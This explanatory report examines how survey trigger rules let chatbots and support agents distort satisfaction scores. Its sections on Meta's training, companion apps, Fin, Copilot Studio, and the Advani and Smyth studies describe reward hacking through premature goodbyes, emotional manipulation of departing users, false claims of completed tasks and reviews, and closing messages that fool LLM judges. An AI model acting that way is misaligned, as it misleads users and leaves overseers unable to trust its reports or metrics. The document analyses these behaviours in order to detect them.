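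Goodbyes probably account for little of the 28%. The share of replies containing "bye" rose by about two percentage points. If each extra goodbye drew hearts at twice the average rate, as goodbyes did in the training data, the total would have risen by about 2%. Han and colleagues found that the most visible change was a more cheerful tone, and that the largest gains came in role-play, relationship support and companionship. Dropping follow-up questions may also have contributed, since it too brings a conversation to a close, without the word "bye". But a company looking only at the 28% would have had little reason to suspect that its chatbot was ending conversations too soon.

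Meta's test measured hearts per prompt, which makes this harder to see. If users give at most one heart per conversation, at the end, shorter conversations raise that rate even when the same number of conversations end with a heart. A 10% cut in prompts per conversation would raise it by 11%. Measuring hearts per conversation would avoid this problem but would favour longer chats, which offer more chances for a heart.

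The result for the moderate version is also less certain than the result for the aggressive one. Its 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 1% to 19%, and should probably be wider, because the calculation treats every prompt as independent even though many came from the same users.

The moderate version is still the more worrying of the two for anyone who has to catch this behavior. Han and colleagues classed it as showing no visible reward hacking (exploiting a flaw in the reward) because it didn't repeat itself the way the aggressive version did. But its goodbyes had nearly tripled and its follow-up questions had halved. Someone reading a sample of its transcripts would have found polite, slightly brisk conversations that each looked fine.

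The reward model scored each reply by how likely it was to get a heart right away. Saying goodbye therefore brought an immediate reward, so Farquhar and colleagues' short-sighted training would not have prevented the behavior.

Unlike survey respondents, users in the Meta experiment gave hearts on their own initiative, at any point, and no trigger rule decided when to ask. The chatbot therefore learned to imitate the moment at which people like to give feedback, not to make a feedback prompt appear. Under a rule that shows the survey when the chat closes, the same habit would also make the prompt appear. That might make the pressure stronger than it was at Meta, but nobody has published an experiment that tests this.

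### Keeping the user in the conversation

Companion apps, which offer chatbots as friends or partners, often do the reverse. They earn money from subscriptions, purchases and advertising, so they usually earn more from users who stay longer. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, tested what happens when a user tries to leave.

Some people say goodbye to chatbots. In three sets of real conversations, between 11% and 23% contained a farewell, and among the longest conversations the share was over half. A farewell is a clear signal to the software that the session is about to end.

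They then audited six apps with 200 conversations each. GPT-4o played the user, exchanged four pairs of messages with the chatbot and sent a farewell such as "I think I'll log off now." Two of the researchers classified each reply. On five of the apps, 37.4% of replies used emotional manipulation, with rates from 13.5% on Chai to 59% on PolyBuzz. The sixth, a wellness app called Flourish, produced no manipulative replies, so the share across all 1,200 farewells was about 31%. The most common tactic was to suggest that the user was leaving too soon. Chatbots also claimed to need the user, hinted at something interesting still to come and, in role-play, grabbed the user's arm.

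The audit recorded only what the chatbots wrote, so it can't show why they used the tactic. A company might have put it in the chatbot's instructions, training on engagement might have produced it, or a user might have created a character with a clingy personality. The audit found no use of the tactic by Flourish, which is a public benefit corporation. That fits an explanation based on business incentives, but one app is weak evidence.

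Experiments with more than 3,300 US adults then tested whether the tactics prolong conversations. In the first, 1,161 people chatted with a companion for 15 minutes, sent a farewell and received one of six replies. They could leave at once or stay for up to ten more minutes. After a neutral goodbye, people sent an average of 0.23 further messages and stayed 16 seconds. After "before you go, I want to say one more thing", they sent 3.60 and stayed 98 seconds. De Freitas and colleagues summarise the largest effect as a 14-fold increase in engagement, though 3.60 is nearly 16 times 0.23. The other four tactics also raised the average, to between 0.93 and 1.59 messages.

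Curiosity explained much of the effect of the "one more thing" message, and anger explained part of the extra typing after the more forceful ones. Enjoyment did not explain why people stayed. In 250 continued conversations that the researchers read, about three quarters of users repeated that they wanted to leave, and more than 40% answered politely, some of them reassuring the chatbot. In a second experiment, with 1,160 people, the "one more thing" message worked as well after five minutes of conversation as after 15, so its effect doesn't seem to depend on a long relationship.

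These replies may hurt the companies later. In the last experiment, 1,137 people read a short exchange and rated from 0 to 100 how likely they would be to stop using such an app. A plain goodbye scored 46. The arm-grabbing reply scored 74 and the needy one 70, and both also made people more inclined to warn others and to think the company deserved a lawsuit. But the "one more thing" message, which had held people longest, scored 43 and did not differ significantly from the plain goodbye on any of these measures.

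All of these studies measured engagement and attitudes, but none collected satisfaction ratings after a delayed exit. If ratings follow the same pattern as the intention to stop using the app, users surveyed at the end of the chat would give lower ratings after the crude tactics but not after the most effective one. An assistant that had just given a bad answer could use that tactic to get another attempt before the survey. Where a positive message can trigger the survey, as in Fin, a user's polite reassurance might be enough to trigger it.

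### Why the ending weighs so much

The stopping example assumed that users judge a session by its last exchange. Psychologists have evidence for a similar effect called the peak-end rule, in which people remember an experience largely by its most intense moment and its final one, and give little weight to how long it lasted.

Kahneman, Fredrickson and colleagues (1993), in *When More Pain Is Preferred to Less*, asked 32 people to hold a hand in painfully cold water (14°C) for 60 seconds. In another trial, the same people held the other hand in 14°C water for 60 seconds, then kept it there for 30 more while the water warmed to 15°C, which is still unpleasant but less so. When they had to choose which trial to repeat, 69% picked the longer one, even though it included all the pain of the shorter one and added more.

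Studies of painful medical procedures found the same thing. In *Patients' Memories of Painful Medical Treatments*, Redelmeier and Kahneman (1996) had patients report their pain every minute during a colonoscopy. Patients' later ratings of their total pain correlated with the pain at the worst moment and in the last three minutes, but had little to do with the length of the procedure, which ranged from 4 to 67 minutes. In *Memories of Colonoscopy*, Redelmeier, Katz and Kahneman (2003) reported a randomised trial of 682 patients. For half of them, the doctor left the tip of the instrument in place for a short time at the end, which was uncomfortable but less painful than what came before. Those patients rated the whole experience 4.4 out of 10 for unpleasantness, compared with 4.9 for the others.

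The half-point difference came from changing only the ending. It is fairly small, so a good ending probably can't make up for a terrible session.

The rule favours ending a chat right after a good exchange. Suppose a user would score three exchanges 2, 2 and 5. The average is 3, but the peak and the end are both 5. If a fourth exchange scores 2, the overall average falls only to 2.75, while the average of peak and end falls from 5 to 3.5. This calculation treats the best exchange as the peak. If the user remembers the worst one most vividly, the average of peak and end would instead fall from 3.5 to 2. The pain experiments don't show which exchange would count as the peak, because they involved no pleasant moments.

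Reviewing earlier psychological work in *Human Evaluation of Conversations is an Open Problem*, Smith, Hsu and colleagues (2022) note that the most recent information has more influence when people give a judgement immediately. The end of a chat should therefore affect a survey that appears as the chat closes more than one sent later.

Amazon's Alexa Prize, a competition between university teams, is a natural place to look for this in chatbots because a fixed rule determined when users were asked for a rating. Users talked to a bot for as long as they liked. When the conversation ended, the bot handed over to a separate system, according to *Conversational AI* (2018), and that system asked for a rating from one to five. *Neural Response Ranking for Social Conversation* (2018) reports that users rated fewer than half of the conversations in the 2017 contest.

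*Tartan* (Larionov, Kaden and colleagues, 2018) describes a bot that, under the contest's rules, had to stop immediately when Amazon's software detected that a user wanted to leave. The software often missed users' hints, so the team added a goodbye script. When the script picked up a hint, the bot asked whether the user would like to stop and exchanged a few pleasantries before ending the conversation. Conversations that ended this way had ratings 11% higher than those that Amazon's software cut off, or about a third of a point on an average rating of 3.

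The team concluded that the script had caused the increase, since the two groups of conversations seemed otherwise alike and the script added nothing of substance. That may be right, but the team didn't assign endings at random. A user who snaps "stop" is more likely to trigger Amazon's software, and one who trails off politely is more likely to get the script, so the two groups may have differed in mood from the start. Users who told the same bot at the beginning that they felt great gave ratings 1.4 points higher than those who said they were unhappy. A friendly goodbye might also create a selection effect by persuading more of the contented users to stay for the rating question.

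Larionov and colleagues also trained a model to predict ratings from transcripts. Its errors were smaller when it was given only the second half of a conversation (1.24 points) than when it was given only the first (1.44), and smallest when it was given the whole conversation. This is consistent with endings weighing more in users' ratings. But they point out that a breakdown bad enough to make the user leave always comes at the end of a conversation, so the second half would be more informative even if users weighed every minute equally.

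People wrote Tartan's script without any training process that optimized for ratings. Still, the case shows that a few friendly sentences before a fixed survey may raise ratings as much as a noticeable improvement in the bot, and training on the same ratings would reward such sentences.

### Assistants that can close the chat

Most assistants can only encourage a user to leave, but since August 2025 some versions of Claude have been able to end a conversation. Anthropic's *Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 can now end a rare subset* (2025) describes the feature as mainly a precaution in case the model's welfare matters, for use when someone persists with abusive or harmful requests. Claude should end a chat only as a last resort, after several attempts to redirect it, or when the user explicitly asks. It should not do so when someone may be at imminent risk of harming themselves or others. The user can't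 add messages to a conversation that Claude has ended, but can start a new one, edit an earlier message or give feedback.

Anthropic has since added the feature to its coding agent. Claude Code Docs' *Tools reference* lists an EndConversation tool, which Claude can use without asking for permission in rare cases of sustained abuse. If the user wants to stop, Claude must get confirmation first. Sood (2026) reports in *Anthropic is cracking down on people who bully Claude* that Anthropic added a ban on repeated, needless cruelty towards its models to its usage policy in October 2026, and enforces it mainly by ending the chat.

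Anthropic describes the situations in which Claude ends a chat as extreme edge cases but gives no rate. *The LLM Has Left The Chat* (2025) measured how often models leave when they are offered the option more freely. It gave many models real conversations to continue, along with one of three ways to leave: a tool to call, a phrase to write, or a direct question about whether they wanted to leave. The models left between 0.28% and 32% of the time, depending on the model and method. The paper estimated a rate of 0.06% to 7% in real use, after correcting for false positives and for earlier replies having been written by other models. In up to 13% of the continuations, a model left without having refused the request.

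Those figures show roughly how much a chat-ending tool could move a survey score. In the earlier example, the full score was 4.1. Suppose the product doesn't survey conversations that the assistant ends, and every user in them would have given a 1. If the assistant ends one session in 1,000, the observed score rises by 0.003, too little to notice. If it ends 7%, the score rises by 0.23. At the rates Anthropic describes, Claude's tool is harmless in this respect. An assistant with a looser instruction, such as to end conversations that are no longer productive, could raise the score by closer to 0.23, because unproductive conversations are the ones with unhappy users.

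If the product does survey users after the assistant closes the chat, the assistant has an incentive to close chats with pleased users and keep chats with angry users open. PolyAI's phone agents are in this position because they can start the survey by hanging up.

### Hospitals and a fixed payment threshold

When the reward is large, it can strongly affect how institutions time their decisions under a fixed rule. Long-term care hospitals in the United States, which take patients who need weeks of treatment, are an example. Medicare, the public insurance programme, pays them relatively little for a short stay and much more once the stay reaches a number of days that depends on the patient's diagnosis. A hospital can't change this threshold, but it decides when to discharge the patient.

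Einav, Finkelstein and Mahoney (2018), in *Provider Incentives and Healthcare Costs*, found that the payment jumps by about $13,500 on that day and that discharges rise sharply just after it. The extra patients discharged then are healthier than those discharged at other times, which suggests that some could have gone home earlier. Hospitals were in effect keeping stays open until the threshold and ending them soon afterwards.

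Einav and colleagues also found no compelling evidence that the practice affected mortality. The cost fell mainly on Medicare. They estimated that a different payment schedule could save about $2,100 per admission, or 5% of payments, without leaving the hospitals worse off.

Patients don't suddenly recover on the day they reach a payment threshold, so a jump in discharges on that day is hard to explain by medical need. A company whose survey has a numerical cut-off could look for a similar jump in when its assistant ends conversations. The hospital case differs in that managers know the payment rule and can calculate what a day is worth, while a chatbot trained on ratings need not do either. The hospitals' incentive was also financial, with no survey involved.

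### Telling good service from steering

Ending a conversation after a success is often good service, because a customer with a working answer usually wants to leave, and an assistant that keeps asking whether there's anything else is annoying. In the stopping example, 15 of 16 users got an answer that worked. If the company wants to know what share of users were eventually helped, 93.75% is the correct figure.

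This objection is right about many individual endings, and it means that a high rate of endings after success is not enough to conclude anything. But it holds only if the success is real, and an agent may also end a session after a false success. The score is also misleading for a company that uses it to measure how good the answers are, or to compare two assistants whose conversations end in different ways, even when every ending suits the user.

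A company can test whether the survey is causing the endings by changing only when the survey appears. It would randomly assign users to two copies of the same assistant. Users of the first copy would get the survey when the chat closes, while users of the second would get it at a time that nothing in the chat can change, such as 24 hours after their first message. After training each copy on its own ratings, the company would show both the same unfinished conversations and record how often each tries to end them.

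If the system ends sessions only to serve users well, both copies should learn to close when the user has finished. If the first copy closes more often than the second after a pleasing answer, or keeps the session open longer after a poor one, the timing of the survey is the likely reason. Comparing the copies on the same set of unfinished conversations matters because they will also learn to give different answers, so their live conversations would soon stop being comparable.

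Testing an assistant that has no information about the survey requires the training step. Suppose a company has already trained its assistant on ratings collected at the end of a chat, and then tests a different survey rule on half of its users. The assistant will behave the same way under both rules because it has no access to either, and the company may wrongly conclude that the survey had no influence. If the assistant can read the rule, the company can skip the training step and check whether the assistant ends conversations differently when its instructions describe a different rule.

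A second measurement shows whether the endings hurt users. In a random sample of live sessions where the assistant was about to say goodbye, the company could replace the goodbye with a neutral question about whether anything is still unsolved. If many users raise a problem, the assistant was leaving them too early. If hardly any do, it was reading them correctly, and even if the first test shows that the survey changed the timing, the score is wrong but users have lost nothing.

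None of this takes many conversations, because how a session ended is visible even if the user gave no rating. About 1,300 independent replies per copy would be enough to detect a rise in goodbyes as large as the one in Meta's moderate version, from 0.72% to 2.0% of replies.

A company could run a first round with simulated users, but the result depends on the simulator. Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025), in *Flipping the Dialogue*, note that an ordinary assistant model told to play a user rarely ends a conversation, which makes every goodbye from the assistant look premature. They instead trained models on about 344,000 real ChatGPT conversations to write the user's side, including a signal for when the real person left. With a simulator like this, the company can count how often the assistant wraps up before a typical user would have left. However, real users mostly leave without giving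 explicit feedback, so the data record when people left but seldom whether they were satisfied.

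## Producing the events that fire a survey

Many trigger rules send the survey after a sign of success, such as a ticket marked "solved", a session labelled "resolved" or a customer's "thanks", rather than when the conversation ends. The software that sends the survey can't check whether the customer's problem has gone away. It relies only on a record, which the assistant often writes or prompts the customer to create.

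An agent with permission to change a ticket's status can directly record the event that fires a survey. A customer can also trigger that event by typing "thanks" or pressing a "Yes" button, usually in response to something the assistant has just said. If nobody acts before a timer runs out, the software classifies the customer's silence, and the result can depend on the assistant's last message.

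Intercom's *Fin Agent Status Updated Event*, written for developers who connect Fin to their own chat software, describes a message Fin sends to report that a conversation is "escalated", "resolved" or "complete". A rating request may follow "complete" if the business has turned the survey on. Intercom's *Submit a CSAT rating* states that "Fin decides when to ask for a rating", based on the business's settings. "Fin" here probably means the whole product, including its ordinary code, not just the language model that writes the answers. A developer receiving these messages can't easily tell which part made the decision.

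### What silence means in Copilot Studio

Copilot Studio assigns one of three outcomes to each session in which the user actively engages: resolved, escalated or abandoned. Microsoft divides resolved sessions into "resolved confirmed", where the user agreed that the conversation was a success, and "resolved implied", where the software infers success without asking.

The inference depends on how the builder has set up the agent. In the older "classic" mode, the agent must have reached the topic that asks "Did that answer your question?", and the user must have let the session time out without answering. Under generative orchestration, a language model assembles a plan from the available topics, tools and documents. In this mode, a session that times out counts as resolved unless a plan is still waiting for the user's input, in which case it counts as abandoned.

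Suppose a user asks why a parcel is late, reads the reply and leaves annoyed, without getting any help. The session counts as resolved if the reply was a vague answer, because no plan is waiting, but as abandoned if the agent asked for the order number. According to Microsoft, agents in this mode can write their own questions when information is missing, so the agent has some influence over the session's label.

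Suppose 100 users leave without sending another message, and in 40 of those sessions the agent had just asked for a detail. Under Copilot Studio's rule, the company's dashboard shows 60 sessions resolved and 40 abandoned. An agent that guessed instead of asking would have had 100 resolved sessions, but would probably have helped fewer people. Cursor's coding agent learned the opposite habit of asking clarifying questions to put off risky edits, because its reward did not penalize questions.

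Read literally, the rule also makes it risky to ask "Did that answer your question?", because a satisfied user who ignores the question seems to leave a plan waiting, and the session would then count as abandoned. But on the default path, the survey appears only after the user answers "Yes" to that question. An agent judged on both its resolution rate and its ratings would therefore do best to ask only when it expected a "Yes".

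Builders already change wording to change how conversations are labeled, sometimes for good reasons. In the forum thread *Copilot Studio marking completed chat's as abandoned*, one answer recommends adding a closing question with "Yes" and "No" options, then ending the conversation, so that the software counts it as resolved. This doesn't change the help users received, but it makes the record more accurate if the chats really were complete.

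When the agent runs the transfer step, the session ends with the label "escalated", and the user may never reach the rating question. On the default path, a user who answers "No" doesn't get that question anyway, so early escalation changes the ratings only by removing people who would have answered "Yes", including those who would then have given a poor rating.

Microsoft also lets a builder attach an outcome, such as "resolved confirmed", to a tool. If a builder attached that outcome to a refund tool, a session in which the agent ran the tool would presumably count as a confirmed success, even though the customer had confirmed nothing.

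### Fin and the well-placed question

Fin's labels work in a similar way, but they also determine the bill. *Fin AI Agent outcomes* (Sher) lists a price of $0.99 per resolution. A resolution is "confirmed" if the customer replies with something like "Ok thanks", and "assumed" if the customer leaves after an answer without asking for more help. When Fin runs on another company's support software, 24 hours of silence counts as an assumed resolution.

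| What happens last | Copilot Studio, generative orchestration | Fin |
|---|---|---|
| The user confirms that the answer helped | Resolved confirmed, if the agent reached the closing question | Confirmed resolution |
| The agent answers and the user leaves | Resolved implied | Assumed resolution |
| The agent asks for a missing detail and the user leaves | Abandoned | Abandoned |
| The agent hands over to a human | Escalated, even if nobody takes over | Escalated, or a "Procedure handoff" if the business designed the handover as the intended result |

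If a customer leaves in frustration after an answer, the conversation counts as an assumed resolution unless Fin detects the frustration and hands the conversation over. Sher also describes a case in which the customer asks for a person and Fin first collects some information, as the business has instructed. If the customer gives up at that point, the conversation still counts as resolved. On the phone, according to Intercom, Fin achieves an outcome when the call ends after the caller has asked a question and received at least one answer from the company's help content.

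Intercom removes a resolution from the bill if the customer returns to the same conversation for more help. But this correction relies on the customer coming back, and many unhappy customers don't.

There is little public evidence on how often these labels are wrong. In *Fin's flawed resolution assumption*, bosbeest (2025) checked four weeks of tickets and found that Fin had not solved 9 of the 16 marked as resolved. This is one dissatisfied customer's count, so it can't give a general rate. Survey ratings can reveal some of these errors. Another customer, Trevor of MultiTracks.com, wrote in *Workflow triggers for when user submits Fin CSAT* in February 2025 that Fin counted many people as assumed resolutions after they gave it a bad rating, never got an answer and never came back.

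If only a positive reply triggers the survey, a user's "Ok, thanks" both confirms the resolution and sends the survey. An AI system may do little harm to the score by asking "Did that help?" after every answer, but if it asks only after easy answers, it selects easy cases for the survey.

For example, suppose Fin has 500 easy conversations and 500 hard ones. Customers who reply positively give an average rating of 4.8 after an easy conversation and 4.0 after a hard one, where some are thanking Fin only to be polite. Without a closing question, 20% of each group reply positively and get the survey, and all of them answer it. That gives 100 ratings from each group and an average of 4.4. If Fin asks "Did that help?" every time and the share rises to 50% in both groups, the average is still 4.4. If Fin asks only after easy conversations, there are 250 easy ratings and 100 hard ones, and the average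 rises to 4.57 even though Fin's answers to customers haven't changed.

This trick is much less effective if the business also surveys customers who stop replying after an answer, because customers with hard problems get the survey too. The closing question then mainly affects how soon the survey arrives.

These possibilities are deductions from the published rules. Nobody has reported that Fin or a Copilot Studio agent chooses its closing questions to influence a survey.

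### Handing over the conversation and the rating

A handover can also change who receives the rating. According to Byrne's *Teammate changes conversation state*, when several agents have taken part in an Intercom conversation, the rating goes to a human if there was one, otherwise to Fin, and otherwise to a simpler chatbot. So if Fin struggles for ten messages and then passes the customer to a person, the rating from a survey at the end goes to that person.

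In the earlier example of 1,000 conversations, customers would rate 700 a 5 and 300 a 2. If Fin keeps them all and everyone answers, its average is 4.1. If it hands 200 of the bad ones to human agents, its average rises to 4.625. If the humans fix half of those 200, 100 customers give a 5 and 100 still give a 2, for an average of 3.5. The humans look much worse than Fin, even though they solved 100 problems that Fin couldn't.

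Handing over a problem that the AI can't solve is usually good service, so a high average after handovers isn't evidence of gaming. If Fin handed over more conversations, a manager who also tracks the share it resolves alone would see that share fall. The business can reduce the distortion by placing Fin's survey before the human joins, and Sher notes that a second survey can then cover the human's part.

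The survey can also rate a human for work that Fin did. In Intercom's example, a human passes a conversation back to Fin and Fin resolves it, but the survey still rates the human. Fin's last answer can therefore raise or lower the human's score without affecting its own.

Intercom has one trigger that Fin can't set off by itself. According to Byrne, the workflow that starts when a "teammate" closes a conversation runs only if that teammate is human and a human has replied at least once. But a survey built on this trigger never reaches customers whom Fin handled alone, so it can't measure Fin's ordinary work.

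### How often agents report success that didn't happen

In the cases so far, the assistant told the truth and the label was wrong about the result. An agent can also say a task is done when the record shows it isn't, which is a *false success*. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, measured how often this happens in two sets of simulated tasks.

The first set came from tau2-bench, a test of customer-service agents in which a language model plays the customer. The agent can look things up and change a database, for example to cancel a flight or issue a refund. Afterwards, a program checks whether the database is in the right state. Advani collected 9,876 runs by eight model families and searched the agent's last message in each of the 1,730 failed runs for phrases such as "has been processed" or "I'm unable to". A person checked 200 of the resulting labels and agreed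 with 91.5% of them.

| Task area | Runs | Failed runs | False success, as a share of failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 1,797 | 393 | 45% |
| Retail | 4,029 | 895 | 47% |
| Telecom | 4,050 | 442 | 3% |

In the airline and retail tasks together, about 10% of runs ended in a false success. GPT-5.2 falsely reported success in 13% of its failures, and Qwen3-Max-Thinking did so in 79%. The Qwen model writes out its reasoning before it answers, but Advani found that it used this reasoning to justify assuming that the action had worked, without checking the database.

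In the telecom tasks, the simulated customer could check right away whether the phone had a signal, while a customer promised a refund has to wait to see if it arrives. This may be why false success was so rare in telecom. But telecom was the only area where customers could check the result this way, and it produced just 15 false successes. Advani treats the explanation as a hypothesis, since the tasks also differed in other ways.

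The second set came from AppWorld, where agents carry out errands in simulated apps for email, shopping and payments. When the agent finishes, it enters "success" or "fail" in a database itself, and separate tests check what it did. The agent had written "success" in 75.8% of the 1,879 failed runs with an explicit status. Typically it had looked up a lot of information, changed nothing and then declared the task complete.

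That figure covers only two of the four agent designs and only failed runs, and the models date from 2024 or earlier. Advani left out the other two designs because they never wrote "fail". When they entered a status, it was always "success". A survey triggered by that field would go out whenever such an agent declared itself finished.

Newer models also make false claims. In *CodeActionBench* (Lyu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), agents wrote programs to control a simulated two-armed robot. An agent ends an attempt by calling a function named "done" and reporting whether it succeeded, and a hidden checker determines whether it did. GPT-6 Astra wrongly claimed success in 3 of its 20 failed attempts. Claude Opus 5 did so in 24 of 79, across the two software set-ups in which it ran. These numbers are small, and in many failed attempts the agent ran out of time or steps before it could claim anything.

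Work can also be incomplete without failing any test. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked twelve models to review collections of files. The five tasks included checking mathematical proofs, auditing a billing service for security problems and deciding whether a payments service was ready to ship. The files fitted within each model's memory limit, so the agents could have read all of them.

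The researchers recorded what each agent opened and leniently counted a file as covered if the agent had seen even one line unique to it. The agents still missed at least one file in 67.9% of 1,140 runs. In 52.8% of those incomplete runs, the agent explicitly claimed a complete review, and in another 27.5% it didn't mention the gap. Smyth and colleagues call both kinds of report misleading, for a total of 80.4% after rounding. Only the explicit claims are false successes in the sense used here.

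Among incomplete runs, the rate of misleading reports ranged from 59% for Claude Opus 5 to 96% for GPT-5.6-luna. Telling agents to delegate parts of the work to helper agents made complete reviews more common, but when a review remained incomplete, the final report was no less likely to be misleading.

Smyth and colleagues had planted defects in the collections, and agents that skipped files missed more of them. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58% of the defects, compared with 32% for agents that had opened every file. Agents that admitted to a partial review missed 77%, but their users at least knew that the review was incomplete.

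The researchers chose large, scattered file collections because simpler ones didn't reliably produce the behaviour, so the rates don't carry over to ordinary tasks. They suggest that training may reward reports that look complete. They didn't test this, but they note that OpenAI blamed false claims by an earlier model, o3, on graders that rewarded attempts that looked successful.

Neither Advani nor Smyth and colleagues link false claims of success to survey incentives. Their agents had no customer survey to influence, and neither study compared models trained on ratings with models trained without them. The closest evidence for such a link comes from the ticket-booking experiment by Williams, Carroll and colleagues, in which training on simulated users' reactions taught a model to claim bookings it hadn't made.

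### When a false claim brings the survey

A false claim can also fire the survey. If an agent wrongly reports that it has issued a refund, the customer may well reply "Ok, thanks", which fires the survey days before anyone could notice the missing money. If the agent had admitted that it couldn't issue the refund, the customer would probably not have said "thanks".

Whether the false claim improves the average depends on what happens to customers who hear the truth. Advani's airline and retail results amount to 779 real successes, 103 false successes and 118 other failures per 1,000 runs. This example assumes that customers who believe the task is done give a 5, customers who know it failed give a 2, and everyone who gets the survey answers it. For simplicity, it also counts all 118 other failures as admitted.

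| Assistant | Only customers told of success get the survey | All customers get the survey |
|---|---|---|
| Admits every failure | 5.0, from 779 ratings | 4.34, from 1,000 ratings |
| Makes 103 false claims | 5.0, from 882 ratings | 4.65, from 1,000 ratings |

If the survey reaches only customers who have been told that the task succeeded, lying about failures doesn't raise the average rating, because an admitted failure produces no rating. Lying does raise the number of positive ratings by 13%, so an objective that counts positive ratings would reward it. If every customer gets the survey immediately, lying raises the average by 0.31. Surveying everyone therefore removes the selection effect but gives the assistant a stronger reason to hide failures, unless the survey is delayed until customers can find out what happened.

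### Why a language model reading the transcript isn't enough

To avoid these problems, a company might have a second language model read each conversation and decide whether the task is complete, then use that judgement to trigger the survey instead of a customer's "thanks" or the agent's own status report. Advani tested how well such judges detect false success, using five models and five ways of asking. Some judges also received the full task specification, including the actions the agent should have taken.

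Advani scored the judges by AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a judge rates a randomly chosen false success as more suspicious than a randomly chosen real one, with ties counting as half. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect judge scores 1.

On tau2-bench, the best judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, scored 0.64. A company that used it to pick out the most suspicious 10% of conversations would catch 13% of the false successes, compared with about 10% if it picked the same number of conversations at random.

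Advani's main explanation is that confident language misled the judges. Three of the judges gave runs a failure score 0.27 to 0.36 lower, on a scale from 0 to 1, when the agent's closing message claimed success than when it admitted failure, regardless of the actual outcome. Most successful runs probably end with a confident message, so the message is some evidence of success, but it can't help a judge tell real successes from false ones, which end the same way.

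Language doesn't seem to be the whole explanation, though. Deleting the closing message raised Sonnet's score only from 0.58 to 0.64. Deleting everything the agent said, which left only the customer's requests and the tool calls and results, gave 0.61. The full specification didn't help either. The judges had much of the information they needed but still failed to work out whether the right changes had taken place.

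Advani also reports poor scores on AppWorld, where the judges saw only a list of the agent's actions. That test is less informative because every run in it had failed, and the judges' scores had to separate agents that claimed success from agents that admitted failure. A judge that recognised every run as a failure would have had no reason to rank one group above the other.

A much simpler program did better on tau2-bench. It learned from labelled examples which words and phrases tend to appear in false successes, and scored 0.83 on tasks it hadn't seen. When it flagged 10% of conversations, it caught 72% of the false successes, but half of its flags were false alarms. Its score fell to about 0.7 when Advani trained it on airline tasks and tested it on retail tasks, or the reverse, so a company would need labelled examples from its own business.

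Wording can fool this program too. Advani had GPT-4o rewrite admissions of failure as confident claims of success, without changing anything else in the run. The program changed its verdict in 10 of 50 cases, and two of the language-model judges each changed theirs in 11 of 45. If a judge's approval fired the survey, training on the ratings could teach an assistant to write closing messages that win approval. No published experiment has tested this, and the judges in Advani's study date from 2024 and 2025, so newer models may be harder to fool.

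Smyth and colleagues used ordinary code to work out which files the agent had opened. They then gave that list and the agent's report to the judge, Claude Opus 4.8, which only had to decide whether the two matched. A company could check a refund the same way, by looking up the payment in its own records before any model reads the conversation.

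## Which users and conversations reach the trigger conditions

A closed chat or a solved ticket triggers a survey only if the user is eligible for one. Eligibility often depends on the user's history, such as whether they have sent enough messages, come back for a fifth session or gone long enough without seeing a survey. How the assistant treated users earlier is part of that history, so it affects who gets the survey now.

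### A survey at the fifth session

Suppose an assistant satisfies 600 of its 1,000 new users and disappoints the other 400, and the survey appears at each user's fifth session. If 90% of the satisfied users and 30% of the dissatisfied ones reach that session, the survey is shown to 540 satisfied and 120 dissatisfied people. So 82% of those asked are satisfied, compared with 60% of all users.

Suppose a new version treats people with hard requests so badly that only 10% of the dissatisfied users reach the fifth session. The survey then reaches 540 satisfied users and 40 dissatisfied ones, and the figure rises to 93%. The service has become worse, but the only sign of this in the survey data is that 12% fewer people got the survey.

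Both figures follow from a rule about odds, meaning the number of satisfied users for each dissatisfied one:

odds among those asked = odds among all users × (share of satisfied users who get that far ÷ share of dissatisfied users who get that far)

The odds of satisfied to dissatisfied users are 600 to 400, or 1.5. Multiplying by the original ratio of return rates, 90/30, gives odds of 4.5 among returning users, so 82% of them are satisfied. With a ratio of 90/10, the odds are 13.5 and the share is 93%. To reach 93% through better service at the original return rates, the company would have to satisfy 218 of the 400 dissatisfied users.

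An improvement can also lower the score. If the company persuades 60% of the dissatisfied users to keep trying, the survey reaches 240 of them, and the satisfied share falls to 69%. The drop would be smaller if some of those users came to like the assistant, but the example treats satisfaction as fixed.

Training on the ratings wouldn't necessarily teach an assistant to drive people away. If the company credits a fifth-session rating only to the messages in that session, nothing rewards what the assistant did in the second session. To reward that, training would have to cover each user's whole history, which is slow because a fifth session may come weeks after the first. By comparison, Cursor's coding agent gets user feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit, according to Jackson and colleagues.

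Choosing between versions by average rating could reward the habit more easily, but only if each user uses the same version from the first session to the fifth. A short test on existing users provides little evidence about which new version would drive more people away, because most of those who reach the survey have already stayed through an earlier version's mistakes.

### Message minimums and waiting periods

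A minimum number of messages can instead make survey results look worse, because people whose problems are solved quickly never reach it. Suppose a support assistant solves 800 of 1,000 problems within three user messages. The other 200 conversations run to at least five, and half of them end in a solution. The assistant solves 90% of all problems, but a survey that requires five user messages reaches only the 200 long conversations, where it solves 50%.

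The assistant could raise that figure by prolonging easy conversations with needless questions. If this pushes half of the 800 past the minimum, the survey reaches 600 people, 500 of whom have a solution. The figure rises to 83%, even though the assistant solves no more problems and takes longer to solve them.

Real chat logs suggest that long conversations contain more complaints than praise. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025), researchers labelled the feedback in users' messages by hand and found that later messages frequently contained negative feedback, while positive feedback was rare. Feedback was concentrated in later messages in one of the two chat collections they used and spread more evenly in the other. Users made these remarks in passing, so survey ratings from the same conversations might look different.

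Surveys can also require a minimum time spent. The survey tool Formbricks lets a company require, for example, that a visitor has spent 120 seconds on the site or viewed three pages. It applies the random draw only to visitors who pass these checks, so the draw doesn't correct for the exclusions.

AskNicely, which sells customer surveys, lets businesses set a waiting period after sign-up to allow time for delivery or for learning the product. An assistant can't change when this period ends, so if the survey is then emailed to everyone who signed up, the assistant has little influence over who receives it. But if the survey appears in the app at the first visit after day 30, people who gave up in the first week never see it, so this rule has much the same weakness as a survey triggered by the fifth session.

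### How an early survey blocks a later one

Companies often limit how often they survey the same person. By default, after Formbricks shows a user a survey, it shows them no others for seven days, even if they didn't answer. AskNicely gives 120 days as an example of a minimum gap between surveys, and Moveworks surveys an employee at most once every 180 days.

Suppose a customer asks on Monday how to reset a password, gets a good answer and rates it in the survey. On Thursday, the assistant mishandles the same customer's refund. The company shows each customer at most one survey every seven days, so it collects no rating for the refund conversation.

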